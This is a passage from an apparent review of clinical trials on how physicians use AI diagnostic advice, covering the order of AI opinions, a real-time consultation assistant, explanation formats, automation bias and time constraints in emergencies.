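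Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, directly compared showing physicians an AI's opinion before and after they gave their own. They gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. One group saw the AI's opinion first. The other group gave an opinion first, then saw the AI's and could revise their answers.

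| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. That is unsurprising when the AI is more accurate than the physician, since anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise their scores. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial doesn't show which order is safer when that advice is wrong. Among physicians who gave their opinion first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's answer and fell in 12.

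The physician's diagnoses also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of them 48% of the time when it received them first, and 3% when it did not. A second opinion is less useful if the first has influenced it, so the software should complete its own assessment before it receives the doctor's.

In an earlier trial with the same cases, ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to their design, but their physicians were also more used to AI. Training may not close the remaining gap between physicians using AI and AI alone. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a model alone scored 11.5 points higher than trained physicians using it.

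AI can also give advice during a conversation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. In about half, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The doctors could not use any other reference, so the gain over ordinary practice may be smaller. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

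When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The difference was not statistically significant. Since doctors often made the assistant's mistake without seeing its suggestion, their agreement with it would have been weak evidence that it was right.

The assistant seemed to raise accuracy by 44 percentage points on the hardest quarter of cases and lower it by eight on the easiest. Both figures are probably exaggerated, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that unassisted doctors in the same experiment got wrong, and some of those doctors were just unlucky.

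### Explanations, confidence and reflection

In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people deciding alone, but the studies that included them may have differed in other ways.

In a randomised experiment for *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, either unaided or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4.

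| Answer from GPT-4 | Gain over no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, likeliest first | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% for its first choice | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw no explanation, although Spitzer and colleagues concluded that the reasoning helped radiologists find its mistakes. Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from GPT-4 itself, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in all three formats, the reasoning gave no significant advantage.

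The result for lists fits poorly with the view in the FDA's 2022 guidance that a single answer is more likely than a list to cause automation bias. But the comparison is rough, because GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases.

An explanation can also raise trust without improving decisions. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 physicians in Vienna to estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients, before and after seeing a computer's estimate. Some estimates came with a chart of influential factors, some of which were fictional and had randomly generated values. Physicians gave the advice a weight of 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, a difference that was not significant. But they later rated their trust in the system with the chart at 7 out of 10,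 compared with 4 for the system without it.

Prompts to reflect have had some success, as the accuracy cues did in the follow-up to the Lahore trial. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that changing incentives significantly reduced overreliance in an experiment with 180 people, but notes that badly designed incentives can make decisions worse.

### Which remedies fit into an emergency

Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent more than ten minutes on each case, whether the AI's opinion came before or after their own. That might suit a stable patient waiting for test results, but not a resuscitation. The live assistant lengthened consultations by about 35 seconds, from 329 to 364 seconds, which is too long a delay for a dispatcher handling a possible cardiac arrest.

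Explanations may take too long to read in an emergency. GPT-4's step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for a diagnosis alone. At 240 words a minute, they take 47 seconds to read instead of 16, and the clinicians in the resuscitation experiment had only 30 seconds to decide after the report ended. A one-line reason that someone can check at a glance, such as "no pulse recorded", would be more practical, though none of these experiments tested one.

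Deciding before seeing the AI's advice adds almost no time if people would do so anyway, as many of the resuscitation clinicians did. A confidence figure is also quick to read, but it helps only if it is lower when the system is wrong. Cutting false alarms saves time, as long as the system doesn't miss more emergencies as a result.

Dividing the work may save time too. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although the researchers treat this as something to test in further experiments. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that fixed the division in advance, too few to show a clear gain. In an ambulance, software could record when each drug was given and calculate the next dose while the crew decided on treatment. The clinicians Hou and colleagues interviewed mostly asked for this kind of help.
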